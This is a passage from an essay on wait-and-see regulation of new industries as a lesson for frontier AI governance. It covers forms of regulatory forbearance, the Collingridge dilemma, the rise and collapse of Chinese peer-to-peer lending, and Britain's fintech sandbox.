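# What wait-and-see regulation of new industries teaches about governing frontier AI

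## What wait-and-see regulation is and how its results can be judged

Wait-and-see regulation means holding back rules for a new industry in order to observe it first. Governments have done this with online lenders, ride-hailing companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and private spaceflight. It is one kind of forbearance, a deliberate decision not to write or enforce rules for an activity that a government could regulate. Officials also forbear for other reasons, such as winning votes or pleasing an industry, but in wait-and-see regulation they intend to decide later, with better information.

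Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, has made wait-and-see regulation controversial again. The United States government's 2025 AI Action Plan warned against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes this position to dispute it. The history of older industries shows what happened when governments accepted that kind of argument.

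### The forms of forbearance

The simplest form of wait-and-see regulation is to write no rule at all. The Clinton administration declared this its policy for the internet in July 1997, according to *CFTC's Giancarlo on Permissionless Innovation for the Blockchain* (2016), a post on Technology Liberation Front, a blog that favours light regulation. The administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* stated that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. China took a similar approach to online finance. *Regulating a Revolution* (Zetzsche, Buckley and colleagues, 2018) describes the whole country as having been a testing ground. It recounts how a money market fund from the e-commerce group Alibaba reached $90 billion within nine months, making it the fourth largest in the world, before regulators understood what was happening.

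An industry without its own rules is still subject to general law. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) defends regulatory restraint on this basis. Contract law, fraud law and tort law (which lets injured people claim compensation) applied to earlier inventions, and Dickinson argues that they will usually be enough for new ones.

A government can also leave an existing rule unenforced. Holland (2015), in *Voting for Forbearance*, a study of offences such as squatting and street vending in Latin American cities, reserves the word forbearance for this case and defines it as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law". One of Holland's examples is President Obama's 2012 decision to suspend the deportation of people who had come to the United States illegally as children. The immigration authorities had the staff, the money and a clear legal duty to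 act, and the next president could reverse the order. An amnesty differs because the state gives up its right to punish. New industries often have no specific law to break, so for them the word must also cover unwritten rules.

A narrower tool is the no-action letter, in which a regulator's staff tell a firm that they do not intend to take action against it over a described activity. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sent one to Paxos in 2019. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2019), Paxos could test a blockchain system for only two years, with limits on volume, continuous monitoring and regular reports to the agency. Temporary exemptions work similarly. How far a regulator can go depends on the law it works under and how boldly it interprets that law. Zetzsche and colleagues note that Luxembourg's regulator let fund managers identify clients by video chat, while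 its German counterpart, working from essentially the same European rules, felt unable to. They add that case-by-case relief takes up staff time, makes equal treatment hard, and exposes the regulator to liability if a court decides that it had no power to waive the rule.

Some legislatures grant that power explicitly. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reclassified American broadband providers as common carriers in 2015, a long list of statutory duties automatically applied to them, and the FCC used a clause in its governing statute to lift many of those duties. Deacon (2016), in *Administrative Forbearance*, prefers this route to quiet non-enforcement because the agency must act openly and the courts can review its decision immediately.

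In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test products on a limited number of customers under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. Georgetown Law's *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (2025) proposes "policy sandboxes" that would put firms under more oversight than those outside face and let the regulator adjust the settings. A moratorium is a law that bars regulators or lower levels of government from making certain rules for a set time. It often involves pre-emption, in which a higher level of government overrides or bars the rules of a lower one. Under a moratorium, officials may see a problem but have no power to respond until the legislature acts or the term runs out.

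| Form | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Legislature or regulator, often by silence | A new law or regulation; no date applies |
| Unenforced rule | Police, prosecutors, regulators or their political superiors | A change of policy or government, possibly overnight |
| No-action letter or temporary exemption | Regulator, usually firm by firm | Expiry, withdrawal or a breach of the conditions |
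| Waiver under a statutory power | Regulator, by a public decision | A new decision or a court ruling |
| Sandbox | Regulator, which selects the firms | The end of the test, after which a firm seeks full approval, changes its product or stops |
| Moratorium | Legislature | Expiry or repeal; the legislature may also extend it |

The lack of an end date in the first two rows matters a good deal. *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) compares two American agencies that began by issuing warnings instead of rules. The FCC soon turned its warnings about the internet into binding regulation. Cortez criticises the Food and Drug Administration for continuing to rely on warnings about software over the long term.

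### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of why regulation is hard to time is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar of technology David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, people can change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908, it would have been easy to change the car's design and use, but impossible to foresee leaded petrol or air pollution. Decades later, everyone could see the damage, but cities, fuel supplies and daily habits depended on cars.

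Collingridge called this growing dependence entrenchment. Developed technologies rely on one another, so changing one means changing many. Change is harder still when competing firms or nations become so fixed on one path that they only try to move faster along it. Experts with a stake in a technology also tend to defend it against criticism, and large, capital-heavy projects such as nuclear power stations take a long time to build and cost a great deal to undo.

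Collingridge proposed an answer to his dilemma, though people who cite it often leave the answer out. He thought early prediction was hopeless, so he advised decision-makers to choose options that keep mistakes easy to correct. A decision is highly correctable when people can discover an error quickly and neither the error nor its remedy is expensive. This means preferring options with low fixed costs, keeping several alternatives available, building many small units instead of a few large ones, and continuing to monitor a technology after it is established. For regulators, this advice does not favour waiting in itself. A rule that expires after three years or a licence limited to a thousand customers is easy to correct, but an open-ended wait during which an industry gains fifty million users is hard to correct.

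Croy objects that keeping a technology correctable costs money, and nobody can say early on how much to spend on it. In 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring air pollution from cars, because no one knew cars would pollute the air. Collingridge's advice therefore depends on some of the foresight he had ruled out, and Croy settles for a weaker version, that at least some of the paths under development should be easy to reverse. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) adds that in practice flexibility often amounts to only a periodic review, which is seldom enough.

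Edward Parson, a legal scholar, questions how strict the dilemma is. His *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that rules usually lagged behind technology and then largely caught up. New machines often cause familiar kinds of harm, since an innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Supporters of control tend to lose the first one or two fights and win later, as the industry grows and the harm becomes harder to deny. But Parson says catching up only works if the damage in the meantime is gradual and reversible, and he expects more trouble where a technology's capabilities are diffuse, expanding and poorly defined. This suggests that the dilemma is stronger in some cases than in others, which is a reason to look at actual industries before drawing conclusions about waiting.

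### Why governments wait

The most respectable reason for waiting is that regulators know very little about a product when it first appears (Robertson 2023, *For Regulators, It's All About Timing*), so it makes sense to let the market develop a little before acting. Delay can also have option value, which is the gain from waiting to learn more before making a decision that is hard to undo. Dickinson adds that early rules can do lasting damage by locking in immature designs and favouring the large firms that help to draft the rules.

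Governments that hope a new industry will bring growth are usually also competing with other countries for it. Financial centres compete for start-ups, and Britain changed its financial regulator's mandate to require it to consider innovation and competitiveness, according to Zetzsche and colleagues. A government that fears losing an industry to a neighbouring country has a motive to delay regulation that is unrelated to learning about the industry.

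A more ordinary cause is lack of staff, which contributes to what scholars call the pacing problem: law moves more slowly than technology. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, describes an American Congress so short of time and expertise that a new technical problem displaces the last one before members have understood it. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68 per cent of federal regulations had never changed and 17 per cent had changed only once. A slow legislature therefore has reason to start early, but also reason to fear that its first attempt will stand for decades. The pacing problem differs from the Collingridge dilemma, because a legislature that could pass a law quickly would still not know what to put in it.

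Lobbying and the votes of people who benefit from the wait can also keep a government from regulating. Robertson observes that a product's supporters can become an entrenched constituency that resists even valuable regulation. These supporters need not be rich. In a survey experiment in Bogotá, Holland found that 60 per cent of poor voters thought a candidate who promised not to enforce certain laws served their interests, compared with 25 per cent for a candidate who planned to enforce them. A government that began waiting because it knew too little may therefore keep waiting because it fears opposition from those who benefit.

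### Choosing to wait and failing to act

These motives matter because wait-and-see regulation is a choice, and much government inaction is not. McConnell and 't Hart (2019), in *Inaction and public policy*, sort inaction by its causes. It is calculated when officials decide to hold off, for instance until they have more evidence, and ideological when they believe the matter is not the state's business. It is imposed when powerful opponents would block any move, reluctant when officials lack money or tools, and inadvertent when nobody noticed the problem. Wait-and-see regulation is calculated inaction. A government whose inaction is imposed, reluctant or inadvertent has not really chosen to wait.

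McConnell and 't Hart warn that people dispute these labels. A minister who has given in to an industry, for example, will prefer to talk about waiting for evidence. What officials did is therefore a better guide than what they said afterwards. We can check whether they had the legal power and staff to act, announced the decision at the time, collected information while they waited, and kept the means to change course. Holland argues that governments which forbear keep the information and procedures they need to start enforcing again, whereas long neglect leaves them unable to do so. China's early handling of Alibaba's fund looks doubtful as a case of deliberate waiting, since regulators who are surprised by a $90 billion fund were not watching closely. A case can also change from one kind of inaction to another, as when a deliberate pause loses its staff or its political backing.

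### Tests for lock-in, crackdown and learning

Lock-in occurs when an industry's size, users or political strength makes once-feasible rules too difficult to impose. The test is whether officials wanted a rule they could no longer impose. Evidence would include a draft regulation that the agency withdrew, a bill that failed under industry pressure, or a final rule much weaker than the proposal.

American money market funds are close to a textbook case of wait-and-see regulation. They date from the 1970s, when regulation capped the interest banks could pay, and customers use them much like bank accounts. The SEC allowed them under a special rule. Some commentators saw the danger early, and it materialised in the financial crisis of September 2008 and again in March 2020. After 2008 the industry, by then worth trillions of dollars, fought off strict regulation. Robertson finds no fixed size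 at which a market becomes too large to regulate, only that the regulator's options shrink as the market grows.

The test can mislead. A proposal may fail because it was a bad one, and officials who expect to lose may never propose a rule, which leaves no failure to count. Parson's history of late victories is also a reason for patience, because an industry that looks impossible to regulate after five years may accept regulation after fifteen.

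A crackdown is a sudden move from tolerance to severe restriction, with little notice or time to adapt. The test is how much notice firms got and how many survived. A ban that takes effect the day it is announced and leaves one firm in a hundred in business is a crackdown, while a licensing law that gives firms two years to comply, and that most of them meet, is ordinary regulation, even if it is strict. In less clear cases, warnings may have circulated for months before the formal announcement, and some of the firms that closed may already have been insolvent or fraudulent, so the reasons for the closures matter as well as the number.

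Regulatory learning is information gained while waiting that changes the rules later adopted. Showing that it happened requires tracing a later rule to something observed during the wait, through a consultation paper, an official report or the regulator's own explanation of its decision. A rule adopted after a wait is not enough, because officials might have copied it from abroad or written it on the first day.

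Exchange-traded funds, investment funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange, are one example. From the early 1990s the SEC let each one operate only under an individual exemption letter. In September 2019, after more than 25 years of experience with them, it adopted a general rule that let ordinary funds of this type operate without the letters. Learning can also involve heavy losses. Zetzsche and colleagues remark that most financial rules originate in crises or scandals, which means that regulators often learned from customers' losses. A positive result on this test shows that a government learned something, but not whether the knowledge was worth the losses.

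One case can meet more than one test. Regulators may discover widespread fraud while they wait and write sensible rules in response, but apply them so suddenly that most honest firms close too, which is both learning and a crackdown. A crackdown can also end in lock-in if the few survivors grow too powerful to regulate further. Results can differ within an industry, as when regulators shut down small companies but negotiate with the largest one, and they can depend on the year in which they are judged.

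## Peer-to-peer lending in China, 2007–2020

A peer-to-peer (P2P) lending platform is a website that matches people who want to lend money with people and small firms that want to borrow it. Zopa, one of the first, opened in Britain in 2005, and Chinese platforms followed within about two years. By 2017 China accounted for 86 per cent of the world's P2P lending, according to *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation* (Chen, Deakin and colleagues, 2021). By late November 2020 China had no platforms left, and savers were still waiting to be repaid hundreds of billions of yuan. Chinese regulators had no rules specific to the industry until 2015, so its collapse is an obvious argument against waiting, though the strength of that argument depends on what else went wrong.

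### How matchmakers became banks

In the original model, the platform is only a broker. It assesses the borrower's credit, introduces the two sides, passes on the repayments and charges fees. The lender has a claim only on the borrower, not on the platform. Someone who lends for twelve months cannot take the money out after three, and bears the loss if the borrower defaults. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics explained in *A Run on Peer-to-Peer Platforms Shouldn't Be Possible*, a 2018 opinion piece for Caixin Global, that savers cannot start a run on such a platform because they have nothing to withdraw. Governments regulate banks more strictly because banks owe depositors their money whatever happens to their loans, and because they borrow for short periods and lend for long ones.

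Few Chinese platforms remained brokers. Savers had good reason to try them because the government held down the interest that banks could pay. *Lessons from the rise and fall of Chinese peer-to-peer lending* (Chen, Kavuri and Milne, 2021) reports that banks paid about 3.3 per cent a year, while more than 60 per cent of platforms offered between 12 and 24 per cent. Small firms were keen to borrow through them because state-owned banks preferred to lend to state-owned companies, and only 14 per cent of small firms had a bank loan or credit line. As more platforms competed for savers, they began promising to repay the principal if the borrower did not. *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?* (Huang, 2022) dates this change to the years after 2012 and finds that by 2016 almost every platform was acting as an unlicensed bank. Huang explains this with a model in which each platform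 gains more from offering a guarantee as the number of platforms grows and as more savers believe that a platform can always pay.

Between April 2017 and December 2018, Chen, Deakin and colleagues carried out more than two dozen interviews with finance executives, lawyers, judges and officials in cities such as Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Wenzhou. One executive told them that a platform that only matched borrowers with lenders was "doomed", because others in the chain would take most of the profit and leave it with the blame for defaults. The same person described a well-known platform, with more than 10,000 employees promoting it on the streets, that lent to thousands of people at 30 per cent a year, bundled the loans together and sold shares in the bundle to savers at 10 per cent. Borrowers and savers had contracts only with the platform. Other platforms collected money first and looked for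 borrowers afterwards. Chen, Deakin and colleagues call this "transactional ambiguity", meaning that the parties could not be sure what kind of deal they had made or who owed money to whom.

Suppose a platform with 20 million yuan of its own money guarantees 1 billion yuan of one-year loans. If 3 per cent of the loans fail, the platform owes savers 30 million yuan, which it cannot cover from its own funds. Suppose it also raised the 1 billion yuan by selling three-month investment products, because savers like to get their money back quickly. Every three months it must be ready to return the full amount, although its borrowers will not finish repaying for a year. It can only do this by selling new products to replace the old ones.

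While new money keeps arriving, the platform pays everyone on time and the loss stays hidden. But it is now paying earlier savers with later savers' money, which is how a Ponzi scheme works, even if the owner set out to run an honest business. The loss also grows, because the platform owes interest on money it has lost. Then some savers hear a rumour and decide not to renew. The platform cannot recall its loans early, so it pays the first savers who ask for their money and then stops. Any saver who understands this has a reason to leave at the first bad news, even about a different platform. If enough of them leave, the platform will fail even if all its loans were sound. Banks face the same danger, but they can borrow from the central bank in an emergency, and deposit insurance gives their customers less reason to panic.

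The RMB 20 million in this example is realistic, since the average platform had registered capital of about RMB 23.7 million in mid-2014. According to Chen, Kavuri and Milne, only 54 platforms then had more than RMB 50 million, and many platforms were scams from the start.

### Eight years without a regime

*Wait-and-See or Whack-a-Mole* (Xu, Taylor and Ren, 2022) divides China's policy on internet finance into three stages: "wait-and-see" until 2013, a transition until 2015, and a "whack-a-mole" campaign from 2016 to 2020. In the first stage, P2P firms needed no financial licence, and most registered as consultancies. The authorities were lenient in neighbouring fields too. When a start-up sold its own shares to more than a thousand people through an online shop in 2013, the securities regulator stopped the sale but mainly told the founder not to do it again.

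At first the government had little reason to think about P2P lending because the industry was tiny. Chen, Kavuri and Milne believe that inaction became a deliberate strategy after 2011, when a credit crisis that began in Wenzhou damaged the informal lending that small firms depended on, and the government wanted another source of credit for them. In 2013 the Communist Party adopted financial inclusion (extending financial services to people and firms that banks neglect) as a policy, and the State Council, China's cabinet, called for innovation in internet finance. In July 2015 the government launched "Internet Plus", a plan to spread internet technology through the economy. Ten ministries and commissions issued guidelines that gave P2P lending legal status and a regulator, but they still called for "moderately relaxed" policies.

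Chen, Kavuri and Milne write that the authorities also expected to be able to close the whole industry if the worst happened. P2P loans were equal to only 0.3 per cent of banking assets even in 2018. In Collingridge's terms, officials thought the decision to wait would be easy to correct. They were right that they could close the industry, but by then millions of people had money in it.

The authorities were also poorly equipped to notice trouble. A Wenzhou official told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that even in 2015 the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC) knew little about what P2P firms were doing. Chorzempa reports that the CBRC had only two or three full-time staff working out how to regulate thousands of complex platforms. A senior official told him in 2015 that the industry was a hot potato no regulator wanted. Local governments were to supervise the platforms registered with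 them, but a platform could lend all over China, and some local governments benefited from the lending. Chorzempa visited one platform that was backed by a local government and lent to government projects that banks would not fund. The supposedly independent company guaranteeing the loans shared the platform's offices, which the government also owned.

In *哪类个体网络借贷平台容易出问题* ("Which peer-to-peer lending platforms are prone to trouble?"), Huang, Shen and Wang (2015) gathered data on 3,439 platforms, 1,073 of them already in difficulty, and estimated how long different kinds survived. Platforms that disclosed little, had opened recently, quoted extreme interest rates or promised to protect principal and interest tended to fail sooner. The three Peking University economists had no supervisory powers, so a regulator could have found this out too. The government deliberately held back, but it made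 little effort to observe the industry while it waited.

The largest failure was that of Ezubao, in December 2015. The platform was heavily advertised and had about 900,000 investors, and its marketing gave the impression that the government endorsed it. About 95 per cent of the projects on its website were fictitious, and the company paid old investors with new investors' money. Chen, Deakin and colleagues put the losses at more than RMB 50 billion, while Huang lists RMB 38 billion as unpaid. Tens of thousands of people protested, some of them outside central government offices in Beijing.

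### The 2016 rules and the 2018 run

The CBRC published draft rules on 28 December 2015 (Gide, 2016). Ezubao failed that month, so the regulator must have started work on the rules earlier. The rules required platforms to file a record with local officials but set no minimum standards for entry. Huang, Shen and Wang, who finished the first draft of their paper the day the rules came out, feared that this would in practice allow fraud. They also doubted that local finance offices could supervise firms that lent across the country.

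The China Banking Regulatory Commission's final rules, the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Business Activities* (2016), took effect in August 2016 with the backing of three other agencies. They defined platforms as "information intermediaries" and made lenders bear the risk of default. Platforms could no longer guarantee loans or pool savers' money, and they had to keep customers' funds at a commercial bank. Fortune (2016) reported that they could also no longer sell wealth management products and asset-backed securities. A person could borrow at most RMB 200,000 from one platform and RMB 1 million across all platforms. For companies, the limits were RMB 1 million and RMB 5 million. One executive told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that these caps would be "devastating" for platforms that lent to property developers.

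Registration became the hardest requirement to meet in practice, although under the Interim Measures local offices had to accept any complete application and filing was no judgement on a platform's soundness. A Shenzhen lawyer said that the city seemed to require approval from seven government departments. At least 20 per cent of a platform's staff had to be IT workers, and its customers' money had to be held at a bank with a Shenzhen subsidiary. That excluded the small banks, which had charged RMB 100,000 to 200,000 a year for the service. The big banks had little interest in the business and asked for RMB 1 million to 2 million.

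The central authorities kept changing the requirements as well. They moved a June 2018 deadline to December 2018 and added a checklist of 108 questions. A new plan leaked to the press in April 2019 would have required RMB 500 million of capital for a national platform and RMB 50 million for a regional one, but the government never published it. Chen, Deakin and colleagues conclude that platforms could not in practice register. Most of their interviewees worked in or alongside the industry and had an interest in blaming the rules, but the repeated deadline changes support the interviewees' account.

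The rules were also slow to change what platforms did. In its December 2017 compliance checklist for online lenders, the Shanghai municipal government still told inspectors to look for self-financing, pooled funds and promises to protect principal, and told platforms to correct these practices before registering. Outstanding loans continued to grow, by 43 per cent in the twelve months to June 2018. The table gives lending volumes and platform counts reported by Chen, Kavuri and Milne and by Chen, Deakin and colleagues. Most of the figures come from Wangdaizhijia, a website that tracked the industry.

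| Year | New loans (US$ billion) | Platforms operating at year end | Platforms that had failed or run into trouble (running total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3.2 | 200 | no figure |
| 2013 | 15.9 | 800 | no figure |
| 2014 | 37.9 | 1,575 | 395 |
| 2015 | 147.3 | 2,595 | 1,686 |
| 2016 | 309.6 | 2,448 | 3,407 |
| 2017 | 415 | about 2,000 | 4,129 |
| 2018 | 272.5 | 1,021 | 5,417 |
| 2019 | 139.7 | 369 (November) | 5,433 (mid-year) |
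| 2020 | no figure | 0 | no figure |

Platform counts depend on the definition used. Caixin Global's *The Fall of Peer-to-Peer Lending in China* (2018) cites the same website for a peak of 3,383 platforms in January 2016.

The run began in June 2018. In the middle of that month, Guo Shuqing, head of the banking regulator, publicly warned savers to be ready to lose their money if an investment promised 10 per cent or more. Until then, Chorzempa writes, people had believed the government would save them. From the start of June to early August, 268 platforms suspended withdrawals, lost their executives or came under investigation. Outstanding loans fell from over RMB 1.3 trillion in June to under RMB 1 trillion in July. The guarantees and short-term products behind the panic had by then been illegal for almost two years.

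Wangdaizhijia's count of investors in failed platforms rose from 576,000 at the end of 2017 to 2.15 million at the end of 2018. These figures must leave out Ezubao, which alone had about 900,000 investors. The city of Hangzhou turned two sports stadiums into complaint centres. Police stopped a demonstration planned for 6 August 2018 outside the regulator's headquarters in Beijing by rounding up protesters and preventing others from travelling. The regulator also ordered four state-owned companies that specialise in bad loans to help.

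After that, officials encouraged platforms to leave the industry. Hunan, Shandong, Henan and Chongqing banned all their platforms for failing to comply. In November 2019 a national notice allowed platforms to become licensed micro-loan companies if they had at least RMB 50 million of capital, or RMB 1 billion to operate nationally. The regulator announced on 27 November 2020 that no P2P platforms remained.

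The government's clean-up took four years and amounted to a crackdown, since no platform survived as a P2P lender. Firms had plenty of warning that rules were coming, but no stable set of rules they could meet. Xu and colleagues criticise the use of short campaigns. The authorities planned to finish theirs by March 2017 but extended it repeatedly. Each time they suppressed one kind of risky finance, another appeared. Loans to university students grew quickly after the clean-up began, and Bitcoin trading became chaotic after the crackdown on student loans.

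### What the collapse and the shutdown cost

Savers bore the most visible losses. Guo said in August 2020 that about RMB 800 billion (roughly US$120 billion) of their money had still not been repaid. Any later recoveries would reduce the final loss. By the end of February 2021, police had recovered assets worth more than RMB 80 billion, about a tenth of the total. Tang's *South China Morning Post* report, *China's P2P purge leaves millions of victims out in the cold*, describes a woman whose mother had put the family's entire savings, more than RMB 1 million, into one small platform. Local agencies in Beijing rejected all the petitions and appeals that the platform's investors had signed.

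When the authorities switched to closing the industry, borrowers lost a source of credit that was often their only one. P2P loans cost around 10 per cent a year in 2015, about half the usual rate for informal private lending. In a survey of members of Paipaidai, one of the oldest platforms, nearly 60 per cent had never borrowed before. *Consequences of China's 2018 Online Lending Regulation and the Promise of PolicyTech* uses individual credit applications to estimate how the shutdown affected borrowers. It finds that the shutdown harmed their economic prospects, especially those of people whom banks already served badly. This finding is based on credit scores and the kinds of lender that people turned to, which are less direct measures than income or employment. The article also argues that regulators could have contained the risk and hurt borrowers less by restricting only those who were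 likely to default according to a predictive model.

### Did waiting cause the collapse?

More than 60 per cent of the lending in the table took place from 2017 onwards, when the Interim Measures were already in force. Most of the money at risk in 2018 was therefore lent after China had formally ended its wait-and-see approach. Enforcement remained lenient, however. Platforms went on offering guarantees that the rules prohibited, and the authorities did little to stop them. Chorzempa notes that officials knew strict enforcement would lead to large-scale failures. The simplest account, in which China waited, the industry grew out of control and then it collapsed, leaves out this period of lenient enforcement.

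Chen, Deakin and colleagues quote an editorial in Caixin Global saying that people knew between 2012 and 2015 that many platforms were illegally taking deposits and committing fraud, and that existing law already covered both. China could therefore have prosecuted the worst platforms without writing new rules.

The United States applied existing law to peer-to-peer lending. Its platforms began in 2006 with little oversight beyond ordinary banking and consumer-credit rules, and early results were poor. Prosper, one of the two largest, wrote off more than 20 per cent of the loans it had made before 2008. In November 2008 the SEC ordered Prosper to stop selling its loan notes to the public, on the ground that they were securities and had to be registered. Registration was slow and expensive, and it left only Prosper and LendingClub in business among the platforms that sold to the general public.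 The SEC issued more detailed rules in 2015. American regulators also waited, but for about two years, and they acted while the market was still small. The drawback was a market with little competition, in which institutions such as investment funds now supply about two thirds of the money.

Britain waited longer to supervise its platforms continuously. From 2005 to 2014 they needed only a consumer-credit licence from the Office of Fair Trading, which checked that they were fit to hold one. In April 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over and required platforms to keep clients' money separate from their own, hold some capital and arrange for someone to collect the loans if the platform failed. The capital requirement was small, about £1.9 million for a platform with £3 billion of loans. New rules in 2019 required detailed plans for winding a platform down and stronger risk controls.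 Platforms also had to make clear that deposit insurance did not cover these investments.

Despite regulation, 30 of the 133 British platforms on a November 2018 list cited by Chen, Kavuri and Milne had closed or stopped P2P lending. These failures did not set off a general run. The platforms that grew large came to depend less on ordinary savers, and institutions provided more than half of the money at Zopa and Funding Circle, the two biggest. Huang attributes the difference from China to platforms that never took on the risk of default, a market with a few large firms, more experienced investors and stricter regulators. Britain supervised the industry lightly for nine years without a collapse like China's, so waiting cannot fully explain the Chinese collapse.

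Fraud is the most common alternative to late regulation as an explanation for the platform failures. Huang counts 6,292 platform closures in China. In about 19 per cent of them the owners disappeared, and 6 per cent involved a fraud investigation. Another 19 per cent ran out of cash, and in 40 per cent the owners simply closed the business. Fraud was probably more common than these figures show, since a dishonest owner might also close quietly, and Chen, Kavuri and Milne report that it accounted for more than half of the failures in 2015. Even so, many platforms failed without any sign of dishonesty. Late regulation also allowed some of the fraud, because checks on who was opening a platform would have kept out some of the criminals.

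Savers ignored the risk partly because they expected a rescue. An executive in Beijing told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that Chinese investors always assumed the state would protect them as a last resort. According to Chorzempa, many took "Internet Plus" as an endorsement of P2P lending, and platforms advertised their links with the state. The run came soon after Guo's warning, which fits this account. Officials had encouraged this expectation of a rescue by praising the industry for years while supervising it very little.

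Tighter credit probably made the platform failures of 2018 worse, though the evidence for this is mostly the timing. The government was trying to reduce high-risk lending in general, which made it harder for borrowers to repay one platform by borrowing from another. The clean-up may also have led some borrowers to stop paying, in the hope that their platform would close before it could sue them. By May 2019 an industry association in Beijing had published the names of more than 120,000 people it accused of deliberately defaulting.

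The evidence supports the narrower claim that waiting let thousands of thinly funded firms enter and let guarantees become normal before anyone prohibited them. It also left the regulator without the staff and knowledge to enforce rules once they existed. The failure to enforce those rules between 2016 and 2018 then let the losses grow much larger. A small regime in 2012, when China had about 200 platforms, would have cost far less. In 2015, the Peking University economists proposed the main parts of such a regime, which were basic entry conditions, risk controls and disclosure standards.

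### What later rules on online lending took from P2P

The clearest lesson Chinese regulators drew was that every financial business needs a licence. When he confirmed the decline of P2P lending in November 2020, Liu Fushou, chief counsel of the banking regulator, said that all financial activities had to come under unified regulation. The authorities had already begun tightening rules for other online lenders. In late 2017, according to CGTN's *China cracks down on online micro-lending firms with new rules*, they told micro-lenders to stop offering online loans without a stated purpose, barred financial institutions from funding them and prohibited violent debt collection.

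Later rules dealt with who bears the loss when a loan fails. Many P2P firms had either carried no risk or guaranteed far more than they could pay. China Justice Observer's *China Tightens Regulation on Micro-Lending* (2020) describes draft rules of 2 November 2020 that would make an online platform provide 30 per cent of any loan it made jointly with a bank. The rules were aimed mainly at Ant, the finance company linked to Alibaba, and the authorities halted Ant's share sale the following day. In 2021 the regulator gave finance companies up to two years to meet capital requirements like those for other financial institutions. From 2022 it also limited how much regional banks could lend online, including through any single platform.

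These rules closely fit the failures of P2P lending, and Liu directly linked the licensing policy to P2P lending. The link is less certain for the capital and risk-sharing rules because they responded to a different business, in which platforms found borrowers for banks. The authorities had pushed some P2P firms into that business. Chen, Deakin and colleagues warn that this may have increased the risk to the financial system, since regional banks could then lend far outside their own areas.

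Many of the people Xu and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of a regulatory sandbox, but a Shenzhen lawyer doubted it would work in China. The lawyer said the regulator was already overloaded and officials preferred to react after the event because they feared liability for failures in trials they had approved. In August 2019 China's central bank nevertheless published a three-year plan for financial technology that included a system for managing innovation, which Xu and colleagues regard as, to some extent, a Chinese sandbox.

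## Financial sandboxes in Britain and beyond

China's banking regulator held back from regulating online lenders for years and learned little about them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tried to hold back while watching closely. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox*, a November 2015 report to the Treasury, proposed a sandbox as a "safe space" for testing. The first firms applied in mid-2016, and other countries soon copied the idea. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022). The World Bank (2020) found that about 70 per cent of sandboxes were in emerging and developing economies.

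### How a British test works

According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), an applicant must show that its business is in British financial services, that its product is genuinely new, that consumers would benefit, that the firm needs a sandbox, and that it is ready to test. Firms of any size can apply, and banks such as HSBC and Lloyds have taken part alongside start-ups. In the early years the FCA took applications in cohorts, with two six-month test periods a year, but it now takes them at any time.

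The FCA assigns each selected firm a case officer, who helps to design the test and work out which rules apply. Most start-ups also need a licence, and the FCA usually grants a restricted one that covers only the test. The restrictions are legally binding and can limit the number or type of customers, according to the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019). The FCA can also waive rules, give individual guidance or send a no-action letter, but it has used restricted licences most often.

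The case officer and the firm then agree on safeguards to suit the product. One firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95 per cent of its value, interest-free. The firm might have been unable to keep its promise if several sales had fallen through at once, so the FCA made it hold extra capital. In another test, a computer program sent customers financial advice, and the firm told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that a qualified adviser had checked it. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money was lost.

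The firm reports regularly to the FCA during the test and submits a final report at the end. It can then apply for a full licence, change the product or stop. Every firm must have a plan for closing the test early with as little harm to customers as possible. One firm used its plan in the first year because too few people had signed up.

The first five cohorts, accepted between 2016 and 2019, drew 375 applications. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) count 118 acceptances in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, but the figures the FCA (2026) gave in reply to a freedom of information request add up to 131. The counts probably differ because the FCA's public list names firms only once they start testing, and some never do. Of the 50 firms the FCA reported accepting into the first two cohorts, nine did not test, in some cases because they could not find a partner they needed.

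The sandbox lets a regulator put off deciding whether a new product needs its own rules, while the ordinary rules mostly stay in force. For example, some start-ups wanted to underwrite insurance themselves, but many could not meet the requirements for insurers even for a small test. They could instead sell policies underwritten by an established insurer. A British test has a limited number of customers, a regular flow of information and an end date, all of which China's lending platforms lacked. This makes mistakes easy to correct, as Collingridge advised. The scheme also involves less forbearance than its reputation suggests, because firms still need a licence, even if it is a restricted one.

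### Do firms in the sandbox do better?

Economists have mostly asked whether the sandbox helps the firms that take part. This is hard to measure because the FCA chooses the firms. If it admits the 30 of 100 applicants with the best-prepared plans, a larger share of them will probably survive than of the other 70, even if the sandbox does nothing for them. The FCA reported that 76 per cent of the 24 firms that tested in the first cohort were still active about two years later, compared with 57 per cent of rejected applicants. It acknowledged that it could not know how the firms would have done without its help.

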